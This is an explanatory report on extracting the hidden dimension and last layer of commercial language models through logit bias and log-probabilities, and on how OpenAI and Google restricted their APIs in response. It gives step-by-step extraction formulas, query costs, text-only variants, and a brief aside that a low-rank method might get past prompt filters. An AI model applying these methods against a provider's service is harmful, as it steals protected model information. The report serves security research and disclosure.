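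The attack found 757 dimensions in GPT-2 Small instead of 768 because it measured how many the model effectively uses. At the default precision, the model's internal vectors varied in only 757 directions across 10,000 prompts. At higher precision, they varied in all 768, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were far below the rest. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, reproduced the effect in a toy model by confining its internal vectors to part of the available space.

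The responses can also reveal how a model normalizes its internal vector just before the last layer. Most language models use either RMSNorm, which only rescales the vector, or LayerNorm. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's components, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed vector, which hides the missing dimension. Subtracting one response from all the others cancels the effect of the fixed vector, so the measured dimension falls by one under LayerNorm and stays the same under RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues used this difference to tell the two methods apart in open models, and found the drop that indicates LayerNorm in OpenAI's ada and babbage.

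The attack can still find the hidden dimension when the logits contain small errors. Storing LLaMA 7B's weights at 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 changed neither the recovered dimension nor the number of queries needed. In Khilar's toy model, which has a hidden dimension of 64, the attack found the right dimension at every noise level tested, but the error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise.

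Stronger noise can hide the dimension, but an attacker can average it away if the server draws new noise for each request. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, found that independent noise stopped protecting the dimension after about 40 repetitions of each prompt. They propose computing the noise from a secret key and the internal vector, so that repeating a prompt returns the same noise. This method still protected the dimension beyond 50 repetitions.

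### Reading every logit through a top-5 list

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also accepted logit bias. As in the restaurant review example, an attacker could use the bias to move hidden tokens into the top five, here four at a time.

Let R be the most likely token for a prompt, with logit z_R. The attacker chooses four other tokens and adds the same bias B to each, large enough to bring all four into the top five alongside R. The API then returns a log-probability y for each of the five. Let S be the logarithm of the softmax total in this biased request. For R and for any biased token i,

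y_R = z_R − S

y_i = z_i + B − S

Subtracting the second line from the first removes S, which depends on every token in the vocabulary, and leaves y_R − y_i = z_R − z_i − B. Therefore

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

Suppose R has a logit of 5, token i has a logit of −3, and B is 20. The bias raises token i to 17, so it dominates the softmax total and S is very close to 17. The API returns about −12 for R and about 0 for token i. The formula gives −12 − 0 + 20 = 8, which is the true difference between 5 and −3.

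The attacker repeats this with the next four tokens until the whole vocabulary is covered, which takes 25,000 requests per prompt for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. This gives every logit relative to R, but R can be a different token for each prompt, so each prompt's logits have their own unknown offset. The attacker removes it by subtracting the average of each prompt's logits from every logit for that prompt. This is equivalent to subtracting the average row of W from every row, so the centred logit vectors still lie in a space of at most h dimensions and the rank argument still applies.

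Finlayson and colleagues started from an earlier version of this method (Morris and colleagues, 2023), which recovered one token per request from a top-2 list.

Using one of the five places for R makes the attack more precise, although it leaves room for only four other tokens. Without R, an attacker could bias five tokens and calculate S from the amount by which their probabilities fall short of 1. With a large bias, however, that shortfall is tiny (about 0.000006 in the example), and rounding error can easily exceed it. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the method with a reference token recovered 23.0 bits of precision with 0.25 queries per logit. The method without one recovered 11.5 bits and needed 0.64 queries per logit, because the attacker often had to repeat requests with a different bias. Finlayson and colleagues found the same instability and also kept a reference token.

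The attack does not depend on seeing five tokens or on large biases. Suppose an API returns only the top token's log-probability and permits only biases of 0 and −1. In the restaurant review example, a bias of −1 on "negative" never brings it into view. But it makes "negative" less likely, and "positive" rises slightly, from 70.5% to 72.1%. If p is the hidden token's probability, and y and y′ are the top token's log-probabilities before and after the bias, then

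p = (1 − e^(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

which gives the correct 3.5%. Each logit takes one query, but the method depends on very small changes, and in tests it recovered only 6.1 bits of precision.

Because OpenAI charged by the token, Carlini and colleagues also looked for a way to get more logits from each request. The API had once returned log-probabilities for the tokens in the prompt as well as the answer, but OpenAI had removed that option. The researchers instead gave one token a large bias so that the model kept repeating it, and gave four others a slightly smaller bias to keep them in the top five. Each repetition lengthens the text before the next token, so each position in the answer acts as a new prompt and reveals four more logits.

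The saving is largest for chat models, whose requests include extra tokens (seven for gpt-3.5-turbo). A request with a one-token answer uses 9 tokens to obtain 4 logits, or 2.25 tokens per logit. With a 100-token answer, it uses 108 tokens to obtain 400 logits, or 0.27 tokens per logit.

### The attack on five OpenAI models

Carlini and colleagues obtained OpenAI's permission before attacking five models that were available on January 1, 2024. OpenAI confirmed that every recovered dimension was exactly right.

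| Model | Hidden dimension | Queries and cost for the dimension | Error in the layer | Queries and cost for the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million, $1 | 0.0005 | Under 20 million, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million, $2 | 0.0007 | Under 40 million, $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million, $2 | Not attempted | Under 4 million, $12 (estimates) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million, $200 | Not attempted | Under 400 million, $2,000 (estimates) |
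| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million, $800 | Not attempted | Under 400 million, $8,000 (estimates) |

The layer results cover only ada and babbage. The researchers write that both attacks worked on all five models, but they note under the results table that they did not extract the other three models' layers, to protect the weights. The query estimate for babbage-002's layer is probably a misprint for 40 million, since it equals the figure for the dimension alone while the price is six times as high.

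At OpenAI's request, the researchers withheld the dimensions of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. They published those of ada, babbage and babbage-002 because OpenAI had since retired these models. They then deleted all the data from the attack. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to it.

The attacks targeted a real commercial service, but OpenAI knew about them, so they don't show whether it would have noticed tens of millions of unusual requests from a stranger. The prices were low enough that they would not have deterred an attacker. Recovering the complete last layers of ada and babbage cost $16 in total.

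### An outside estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues had no help from OpenAI, so their work shows what an outsider could learn. They first had to deal with the fact that OpenAI's API could return slightly different numbers for the same request, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. Combining logits from different copies would corrupt a response.

They solved this by biasing only three tokens per request and leaving the two most likely tokens alone. The gap between the log-probabilities of those two tokens does not change with the bias, but it differs slightly between copies of the model, so it identifies the copy that answered. The attacker can then sort the answers by copy and assemble a full response from a single copy's answers.

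They estimated the costs for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and an API that returns the top five log-probabilities. The last column gives the price of collecting 4,096 full responses, which is enough to determine the space that contains all the model's responses.

| Method | API calls per full response | Price of 4,096 responses |
|---|---|---|
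| No log-probabilities, only logit bias | 800,000 | $16,384 |
| Five biased tokens | 20,000 | $410 |
| Four biased tokens and a reference | 25,000 | $512 |
| Three biased tokens, with four copies answering at random | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Any further response, once that space is known | 800 | – |

The first row is probably too low because it uses eight calls per token, which corresponds to a base-10 logarithm. A search that halves the range at each step would need about 27 calls per token to reach the stated precision. This would bring the total to about 2.7 million calls per response and the price to more than $50,000.

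The saving in the last row comes from the low rank. In the four-token model, suppose an attacker has the first two responses and learns that a new prompt gives the first two tokens logits of 4 and 3. The only combination of the earlier responses that fits is their sum, so the other two logits must be 7 and 1. For a real model, about 4,096 logits determine the remaining roughly 96,000. An attacker who wants many full responses, for example to train a copy, can therefore get each one for a small fraction of the original cost. The preparatory work needs doing only once, and whoever does it could publish the result for others to use.

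Finlayson and colleagues first tested their method on open Pythia models with hidden dimensions from 512 to 1,024. Each time, the singular values dropped exactly at the model's hidden dimension. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 responses from the 0125 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The drop came between 4,600 and 4,650, which they took as an upper limit on the hidden dimension, and their best guess for the actual size was 4,096.

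They chose the lower number because hidden dimensions are traditionally powers of two (4,096 is 2¹²) and because errors in collecting the responses can only add dimensions. For example, 504 corrupted responses would make a dimension of 4,096 look like 4,600.

The guess is plausible but less well supported than the measurement. Hidden dimensions are not always powers of two. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, and two LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656. The explanation also requires about one response in twelve to have been corrupt. OpenAI confirmed the dimensions of two other versions of gpt-3.5-turbo to Carlini and colleagues, but those numbers remain unpublished, so they can't be used to check the guess.

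Finlayson and colleagues then inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token, since most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 are about that size. The total could be much larger if OpenAI used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. This inference is less certain than the guess of 4,096 it depends on.

### What one layer is worth to an attacker

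The last layer holds a small share of a language model's parameters, about 2% in LLaMA 7B and about 0.4% in LLaMA 65B. It cannot produce text by itself, because it needs the internal vector that the earlier layers compute from the prompt.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. They left open whether such attacks threaten a developer more than distillation does. They suggested knowing the layer might improve other attacks, but did not test this. Finlayson and colleagues thought the harm to providers was limited, since knowing the hidden dimension would not help a competitor improve its own model. They presented the method partly as a benefit to customers, who could use it to detect unannounced changes to a model.

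The attacker's clearest gain is therefore information that the company wanted to keep secret. The attacker also gets cheaper full responses, which help with copying a model's behaviour or reconstructing a hidden prompt, though both were possible before.

Once the attacker has W · G, they can use the logits for any prompt to compute its internal vector, up to the same unknown G. These vectors are the outputs of the layer below, but Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover that layer from them, because it is nonlinear. Earlier attacks that recovered all the parameters of small networks changed the input by tiny amounts and measured how the output responded. A caller of a language model can only swap one token for another, and cannot choose the numbers that enter a layer deep inside the model.

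### Attempts to go further, 2025 and 2026

Later work has recovered the last layer more precisely, at least in small models. Normalization gives every internal vector about the same length, so the vectors lie on a sphere, and W stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. An attacker who finds the ellipsoid's exact shape can determine G up to an unknown rotation, which roughly halves the number of unknowns. Carlini and colleagues had demonstrated this on a model with 14 million parameters.

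*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) calculates that the number of full responses needed grows with the square of the model's hidden dimension. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, these responses would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with 70 billion parameters and prices like those of GPT-4 Turbo, they would cost more than $16 million.

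Computing time would be a bigger obstacle, because it grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension. Extrapolating from ellipsoids of up to 256 dimensions, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors, though they warn that such a long extrapolation gives only a rough idea. Their successful test used a model with 1 million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. They see the difficulty as useful. A forger could not easily produce log-probabilities that fit the ellipsoid, so a provider could use the fit to prove that an output came from its model.

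Some researchers have tried to recover the layers below the last one. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token's vector separately. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) recovered much of the structure of feed-forward blocks in small image classifiers. They sent 8,193 chosen inputs to a block and measured how its output curved as the input changed. The recovered directions for the block's first set of weights had an average alignment with the true ones of 0.92 or 0.94 (where 1 is perfect), depending on the type of block. Replacing a block with its reconstruction left the classifier's answer unchanged on more than 92% of images.

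In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) extended this approach to the type of block that many current language models use. Their copies of blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, some reduced in size, had median errors below 1% when the blocks ran at high precision. At the lower precisions common in practice, the errors ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and no copy matched every stored weight.

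Both attacks assume that the attacker can feed arbitrary numbers directly into a block and read its output. An ordinary API allows neither. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that such access might exist where different machines run different parts of a model. Shi and Fu say that working out a block's responses from the model's final outputs "remains unsolved". *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers an attention mechanism's weights from outputs alone, but in a simplified setting that its authors say has no immediate implications.

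Khilar argues that a better technique would not remove the obstacle, because many different sets of weights below the last layer can produce identical outputs, and no number of queries could distinguish between them. In one toy model, 87.5% of the entries in a weight matrix could change without affecting any output, because the example was designed so that inputs used only 8 of 64 dimensions. Inputs to a real model may use far more of the available space, so the figure is weak evidence of how much of a production model is beyond reach. The argument does show that an attacker can at best learn how a layer treats the inputs that reach it.

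In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied whether a model's behaviour over whole sequences also has low rank, instead of examining individual layers. They built larger matrices from the logits of open models. Each row held the next-token logits for one prompt followed by each of many possible continuations. The last layer's shape does not force such a matrix to have low rank, because each continuation passes through the whole network.

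They nevertheless found that a matrix of much lower rank approximated it well. The singular values fell gradually, whereas for single tokens they drop suddenly at one point. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.54). When the decay exponent is above one half, a fixed rank can achieve a given accuracy however large the matrix grows. A smaller OLMo model had a decay exponent of only 0.37 before training, so the structure appears to come from training rather than the architecture.

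This structure let the researchers continue a target prompt without sending it to the model during generation. They expressed the target prompt as a weighted combination of other prompts, including strings of shuffled tokens. They then sent only those other prompts, combined their logits using the same weights, and drew each next token from the result. The text was coherent and often reflected the target prompt.

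Such a method might get past filters that block harmful prompts, but the researchers did not demonstrate this, because they first had to query the model with the target prompt itself to calculate the weights. They expect a different, weaker model could supply the weights, but left this for later work.

A follow-up paper by Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, gave an algorithm that learns an approximate copy of any model with this low-rank structure from its logits. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. In principle, the copy would reproduce the model's behaviour over whole sequences, which goes well beyond recovering one layer.

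The guarantee does not yet cover real models. It requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the rank d increases, but in the model the researchers measured, the error fell only as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times as large. The researchers demonstrated a simplified version of the algorithm, with a rank of 4,000, on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. It produced readable sentences that did not always make sense, including one about an upset baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

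## How OpenAI and Google restricted log-probabilities and logit bias

Carlini and colleagues thought of their attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial language models. They had a working version in November and notified the affected companies in December. They also warned several companies whose services were not vulnerable to this version, in case a variant worked on them. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack did not work on Claude.

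According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI had already stopped callers in 2023 from combining log-probabilities with echo, a setting that returns the prompt along with the answer. Callers could still use each feature separately. The combination had given them log-probabilities at every position in the prompt, so one request could return information that would otherwise take many.

OpenAI made log-probabilities more widely available by adding them to its chat interface on December 15, 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The researchers sent their warnings the same month.

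### What OpenAI changed in March 2024

Carlini and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google both limited how callers could use logit bias and log-probabilities together. OpenAI still let callers use both in one request, and the bias still affected which token the server picked, but the server now calculated the returned log-probabilities without the bias.

In the restaurant review example, a caller adds 4 to the logit for "negative" and asks for the top 2 log-probabilities. Before the change, "negative" would have appeared in the list, revealing the gap between it and "positive". After the change, the answer is still "negative" about two-thirds of the time, but the list shows "positive" at −0.349 and "mixed" at −1.349, as it would without the bias.

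OpenAI's change blocks the method that pushes hidden tokens into the list beside a reference token. It also blocks a subtler attack that applies a bias of −1 to a hidden token and uses the slight rise in the top token's log-probability. Shortening the list or capping the bias would not have stopped this second attack, but OpenAI's change does because the bias no longer affects the top token's reported log-probability. According to the paper's main text, the attack's formula gives the hidden token's log-probability, but the derivation in the appendix shows that it gives the probability itself.

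OpenAI's changelog has no entry for the change, and developers discovered it when their code stopped working. One developer dated the change to March 3 and correctly described the new behaviour in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Another noticed in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* that the API now returned up to 20 log-probabilities instead of 5.

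Carlini and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI and several at Google DeepMind, write that both companies acted in response to the attack. Forum members reached the same conclusion from the paper. Neither group explains why OpenAI lengthened the list.

### What developers lost

One developer had used GPT-4 to answer multiple-choice questionnaires. A bias of 100 on the letters A to E forced the model to choose one of them and filled the list of the five most likely tokens with those letters, so each request returned a probability for every option. After the change, the model still answered "B", but the list contained "B", "The", "Option" and two variants of "B" with a space or a quotation mark in front. A reply in *Logit_bias not working as expected* explained that the API no longer returned log-probabilities calculated after the bias was applied, because researchers had used them to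 work out model parameters.

Developers can sometimes recover the old biased probabilities from the ordinary ones. Adding the same large bias to every label leaves the gaps between their scores unchanged, so dividing each label's ordinary probability by the total for all the labels gives the same result. For example, if the restaurant classifier should choose only between "positive" (70.5%) and "negative" (3.5%), biasing both by 100 would give "positive" a probability of 95.3%. Dividing 70.5 by the sum of 70.5 and 3.5 gives the same figure.

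The calculation requires every label to appear in the list. If one is missing, the developer knows only that it is no more likely than the last token shown. In the questionnaire example, that token had a log-probability of −17.6, or about two chances in 100 million, so the missing letters hardly mattered. More information is lost when the labels have similar but low probabilities of coming first, because ordinary opening words can fill the list. Labels go missing less often when the API returns 20 tokens instead of 5.

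Other developers had used the bias to remove unwanted tokens from the list so they could choose among the remaining candidates themselves, but banned tokens now stay in the list. The response also doesn't report whether a bias affected the answer. In *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?*, a developer banned the word "Engine" and got the title "Whispers of the Wrench Wizard" instead of "Whispers of the Engine Guru". The developer could see the difference only by comparing two requests.

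### Recovering logits from text alone

The flip test from the restaurant example still works because logit bias still affects the answer. It runs a binary search on the bias for one token at a time, so each answer provides at most one bit of information.

Carlini and colleagues found a faster method that biases hundreds of tokens in the same request. Suppose the attacker knows only that "mixed" and "negative" are each between 0 and 4 points below "positive". Adding 2 to both makes the logits 3 for "positive", 4 for "mixed" and 2 for "negative", so the model answers "mixed". The attacker learns from this answer that "mixed" is at most 2 points below "positive" and that "negative" is no higher than "mixed". With 300 biased tokens, each answer gives 300 comparisons, which the attacker combines to narrow the range of possible logits for every token.

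The attacker learns the most from an answer they can't predict. In the best version of the attack, they therefore choose the biases so that every token is roughly equally likely to be returned, given what they already know. An answer can then provide up to about 8 bits instead of one.

| What the attacker uses | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 log-probabilities with a reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 |
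| One log-probability and a bias of −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Text only, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Text only, many tokens at once | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Text only, many tokens with balanced biases | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The best text-only method needs about 15 times as many queries as the top-5 method and is slightly less precise. The researchers calculate that no text-only method could reach this precision with fewer than about 3 queries per logit, assuming 300 biased tokens per request and logits spread evenly over a range of 100. That leaves little room for improvement under these assumptions, but real logits cluster, so an attack that exploited this might do better.

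For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full response would take 370,000 requests instead of 25,000. Recovering the last layer of a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 takes at least 4,096 such responses, or about 1.5 billion requests. These would cost about $7,600 instead of $512 at the price per request that Finlayson and colleagues assumed in 2024. Time is a bigger obstacle. For example, an attacker allowed 10,000 requests a minute would need about 15 weeks instead of one, and would have to avoid detection throughout.

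OpenAI's change protects the hidden dimension less well than it protects the layer. Finding the dimension alone is much cheaper because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than 4,096 tokens. With 4,200 tokens and 4,200 prompts, the best text-only method would take about 65 million requests and cost roughly $330 at the same price.

These totals are estimates. Carlini and colleagues used log-probabilities in their attack on OpenAI's models, and the code they released for the text-only methods runs without calling an API. In a live attack, small differences between copies of a model could produce wrong answers when two tokens are nearly tied.

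Finlayson and colleagues point out that their shortcut also works without log-probabilities. Once an attacker knows the space of a model's responses, the shortcut reduces the number of requests needed for each further response. With the best text-only method, a new response would take about 15,000 requests instead of 370,000. The attacker could even use a space measured before the 2024 restrictions.

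That shortcut works only while the model's last layer stays the same. It still works after a change to the hidden prompt or an update that leaves that layer unchanged, but not after the whole model is retrained. Neither group's measurements of gpt-3.5-turbo are much use now, because OpenAI scheduled the versions they attacked to shut down by October 2026.

### Other defences and what they cost

Removing logit bias would have stopped every method in the table. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full responses without it, although Carlini and colleagues suspected that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might also reveal logits. Removing it would greatly inconvenience customers, who use it to ban unwanted words, keep answers within a fixed format, and shift a model's output towards that of a fine-tuned version without training the model.

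Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing the bias with a block-list of tokens that the model must not write, so that customers could still ban tokens but no longer encourage them. The researchers say this would prevent their attack, but it would do so only if the returned log-probabilities ignore the block-list, as OpenAI's now ignore the bias. If the server calculates them after applying the block-list, a ban works like an extreme negative bias. In the restaurant example, banning "negative" raises "positive" from 70.5% to 73.1%, and an attacker can then calculate the hidden probability of "negative" as 1 − 0.705/0.731, or about 3.5%.

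A provider could also refuse any request that uses both logit bias and log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about a tenth as much when an attacker has both features. With this rule, a customer who needed an answer restricted by logit bias and its log-probabilities would have to send two requests. OpenAI's version is more convenient because one request returns the restricted answer along with the ordinary log-probabilities.

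Rate limits would have to count biased requests for each prompt. Each request reveals up to five logits, so hiding any dimension up to 4,096 would mean allowing no more than about 819 biased requests per prompt. The provider could not base the limit on the model's real dimension, because the limit would then reveal it. The provider would also need to record every prompt and pool the records of all customers, or an attacker could divide the work among many accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling these records creates privacy risks. One customer could also use up the allowance for a prompt that others need.

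Detecting suspicious patterns of requests would barely inconvenience ordinary customers if the detector rarely blocked them by mistake. However, researchers have often evaded earlier detectors for model extraction and adversarial examples, and Carlini and colleagues think a reliable detector would have to improve on all of them.

Changing the model would remove the weakness that the attack exploits, which is that the hidden dimension is smaller than the vocabulary. One option is to replace the last layer with two layers separated by a nonlinear step, and to make the vector between them longer than the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second layer alone would need more than 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary last layer with a hidden dimension of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues also consider designs without this bottleneck, including models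 that work with bytes instead of tokens, which have a very small vocabulary. These designs would fully prevent the attack and could avoid some problems caused by large vocabularies. But this is the most expensive of the three defences that Finlayson and colleagues discuss, because the provider would have to train a new model.

Disguising the hidden dimension of an existing model is easier. The provider adds extra columns to the last layer and feeds them random numbers. Their effect must be large enough to look like that of real dimensions but too small to change the answers noticeably. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768, appear to have 1,024. But if the server drew new random numbers for every request, an attacker might average them away by repeating each prompt.

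### Adding noise without ruining the answers

Noise in the logits can hide the dimension, but it also makes the model's answers worse. In 2026, Boyle and colleagues published a defence intended to reduce this loss of quality. It borrows from watermarking, in which a provider slightly favours a secret set of tokens so that it can later recognize text from its own model.

Several simple kinds of noise failed to hide the dimension in the researchers' tests. Adding the same numbers to every response does not help, because the responses still vary in the same limited number of directions. Multiplying each logit by a random factor between 1 and 11 badly damaged the model's answers but left the dimension visible. The researchers also sorted the noise into the same order as the logits to preserve the ranking of tokens, but the sorted noise alone revealed the dimension.

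In watermarking, the server often uses the last few tokens to choose which tokens to favour. An attacker could defeat a defence that chose its noise this way by ending every prompt with the same words, which would produce the same noise each time. Boyle and colleagues therefore generate the noise from the model's internal vector and a secret key.

Their preferred method first multiplies each logit by a factor between 1 and 4, chosen separately for each prompt. It then applies the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which barely changes large positive numbers and squeezes negative ones towards zero. Finally, it adds random noise to a quarter of the tokens. The softplus step keeps the leading tokens far enough apart that the noise rarely changes their order. Without the noise, an attacker could reverse the softplus step.

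The table gives results for Mistral-7B, an open model. Accuracy is the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Overlap measures how closely the altered list of the 50 most likely tokens matches the original. The second-to-last column gives the share of probability that moved between tokens, averaged over 10,000 prompts.

| Method | Accuracy | Overlap | Probability moved | Dimension hidden |
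|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.8% | 100% | 0% | No |
| Random noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.3% | 85% | 14% | Yes |
| Watermark-style boost of 2 on half the tokens | 49.3% | 66% | 34% | Yes |
| Softplus alone | 57.8% | 100% | 48% | No |
| Softplus and random noise | 56.6% | 94% | 50% | Yes |

The preferred method lowers accuracy by about one point, but it moves half of the probability. A customer who wants only the text might not notice, but the log-probabilities would no longer reflect the model's real confidence. The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how the method affects more varied text. The researchers' separate test of text quality used a temperature of 0.1, at which the server almost always picks the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, the altered probabilities would affect the wording much more.

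Unlike OpenAI's restriction, this method has the server choose tokens from the altered logits, so an attacker who infers logits from the generated text would recover only the altered ones. The method withstood every attack the researchers tried, but they had broken two similar versions. When the noise was a fixed boost of 1 instead of a random amount, they estimated the dimension at about 3,600, fairly close to the true 4,096. They leave a wider search for attacks to later work.

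### What providers offered in December 2026

OpenAI's current documentation for its chat interface, *Create chat completion*, still lists both features, with biases from −100 to 100 and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position. It says that the bias applies before sampling, but its entries on log-probabilities don't mention that the reported values exclude the bias. It also warns that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

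OpenAI's newer models are more restrictive than this list suggests. According to the changelog, GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, does not return log-probabilities. The November entry for GPT-6.2 does not mention log-probabilities.

Some earlier reasoning models return log-probabilities when the caller turns reasoning off with the "none" setting, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained log-probabilities from versions of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not reliably. In one developer's survey, GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives for each token, while requests for more than one produced a server error on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. These results come from customers' tests, and OpenAI did not announce log-probability support when it released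 GPT-5.1. GPT-6 Astra has no "none" setting, so this exception does not apply to it.

Customers who need dependable probabilities from OpenAI may therefore have to use older, non-reasoning models. OpenAI's documentation still lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without a shutdown date, although the company has scheduled some related versions for retirement.

OpenAI offers other ways to restrict an answer. Since August 2024, its Structured Outputs feature has forced answers into a format the developer specifies. The Decisions API, which became generally available on October 22, 2026, gives typed answers to up to 400 questions per request. Both can replace the part of the questionnaire classifier that limited the model to five letters. The changelog has no mention of probabilities for either, so they may not replace the part that measured the model's confidence.

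Google's newer models also no longer return log-probabilities. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that neither model returned them through either of Google's APIs, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Someone replied that this was "WAI" ("working as intended") and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. The thread does not show whether that person worked for Google, so this is weaker evidence than official documentation. The top-20 list that Liu and colleagues recorded for Gemini probably applies only to earlier models.

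Access to log-probabilities can also depend on which interface a customer uses. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a developer requested them from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and the server rejected the setting as unknown. Anthropic's Claude never had logit bias, and in Liu and colleagues' comparison it did not return probabilities either.

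The reasons for the newer restrictions are less clear than those for the 2024 change. OpenAI's error message reads only "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", and neither its changelog nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason. The companies may want to make their models harder to copy. Another possible explanation is unrelated to security. A reasoning model may reach its answer before it writes the first visible word, so a high probability for that word would be weak evidence of how confident the model was when it began.

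## What log-probabilities still reveal about number formats and hidden prompts

OpenAI's 2024 change stopped callers from pulling hidden tokens into the list of log-probabilities, but the list remained and grew to 20 entries. Researchers have since used log-probabilities to learn things other than a model's weights. A single list can reveal the number format a provider's servers use to compute logits, and much larger collections of probabilities can reveal a prompt hidden from the caller.

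### Finding the number format

Computers store fractions with limited precision, and the formats common in machine learning differ in the gaps between the numbers they can store. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0000001 apart in the 32-bit format FP32 and about 0.008 apart in the 16-bit format BF16. In the two common 8-bit formats, both called FP8, they are 0.125 or 0.25 apart. Coarser formats make a model cheaper to run, and companies rarely disclose which ones they use. The gaps also widen as numbers grow. For example, BF16 numbers are 1/256 apart between ½ and 1, and 1/64 apart between 2 and 4.

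If an API returned logits, anyone could check which format they fit. Log-probabilities disguise the format. As in the restaurant example, each log-probability is the token's logit z minus a constant shared by the whole list:

log p = z − w

where w is the logarithm of the softmax total. Servers usually do this subtraction in FP32, so even if z is a tidy BF16 number, the result is not.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues recover the format by searching for a value of w that makes all the numbers tidy again. The web version of their paper, *precision extraction*, gives an example in which w is about 3.137399:

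| Log-probability returned | After adding w | As a BF16 step |
|---|---|---|
| −1.012399 | 2.125 | 136/64 |
| −2.371774 | 0.765625 | 196/256 |
| −2.828806 | 0.308594 | 158/512 |
| −3.793649 | −0.65625 | −168/256 |
| −4.059275 | −0.921875 | −236/256 |

A constant of 3.14 would turn the first entry into 2.127601, which BF16 cannot store.

The attacker has to test at most 65,536 values of the constant w, because BF16 has only that many values, the first logit must be one of them, and each choice implies one w. The attacker checks each constant against the other entries, allowing an error of 0.00001 for rounding. If any constant fits the whole list, the logits are consistent with BF16. The full search takes milliseconds and tries formats from coarsest to finest, stopping at the first that fits and reporting FP32 if none does.

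This identifies the format but not necessarily the logits. Adding 1/64 to the constant in the example gives another five numbers that BF16 can store, so the absolute level of the logits remains unknown.

A list of 20 entries is very unlikely to fit a much coarser format by chance. A BF16 number has about a 1 in 32 chance of also being a number in the coarser FP8 format, so the chance that all 20 are is around 1 in 10³⁰. The two FP8 formats are harder to tell apart. In a test on a small open model with simulated formats, the search misidentified the finer one as the coarser one 11% of the time, though combining several lists usually identifies the correct format.

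Zhang, Rando and colleagues then collected a list of 20 log-probabilities for each of 100 simple prompts from ten commercial models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite appeared to use FP32. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions appeared to use BF16, and 97% to 100% of the lists for each of these models were consistent with that format.

The BF16 results are better supported than the FP32 results, because the search returns FP32 when no other format fits. Any FP32 arithmetic on the logits before the softmax, such as rescaling them, would erase the pattern, so GPT-4 or Gemini 2.0 could have produced BF16 logits that the server then adjusted. The method also identifies only the format of the logits, and other parts of the same model may use different ones.

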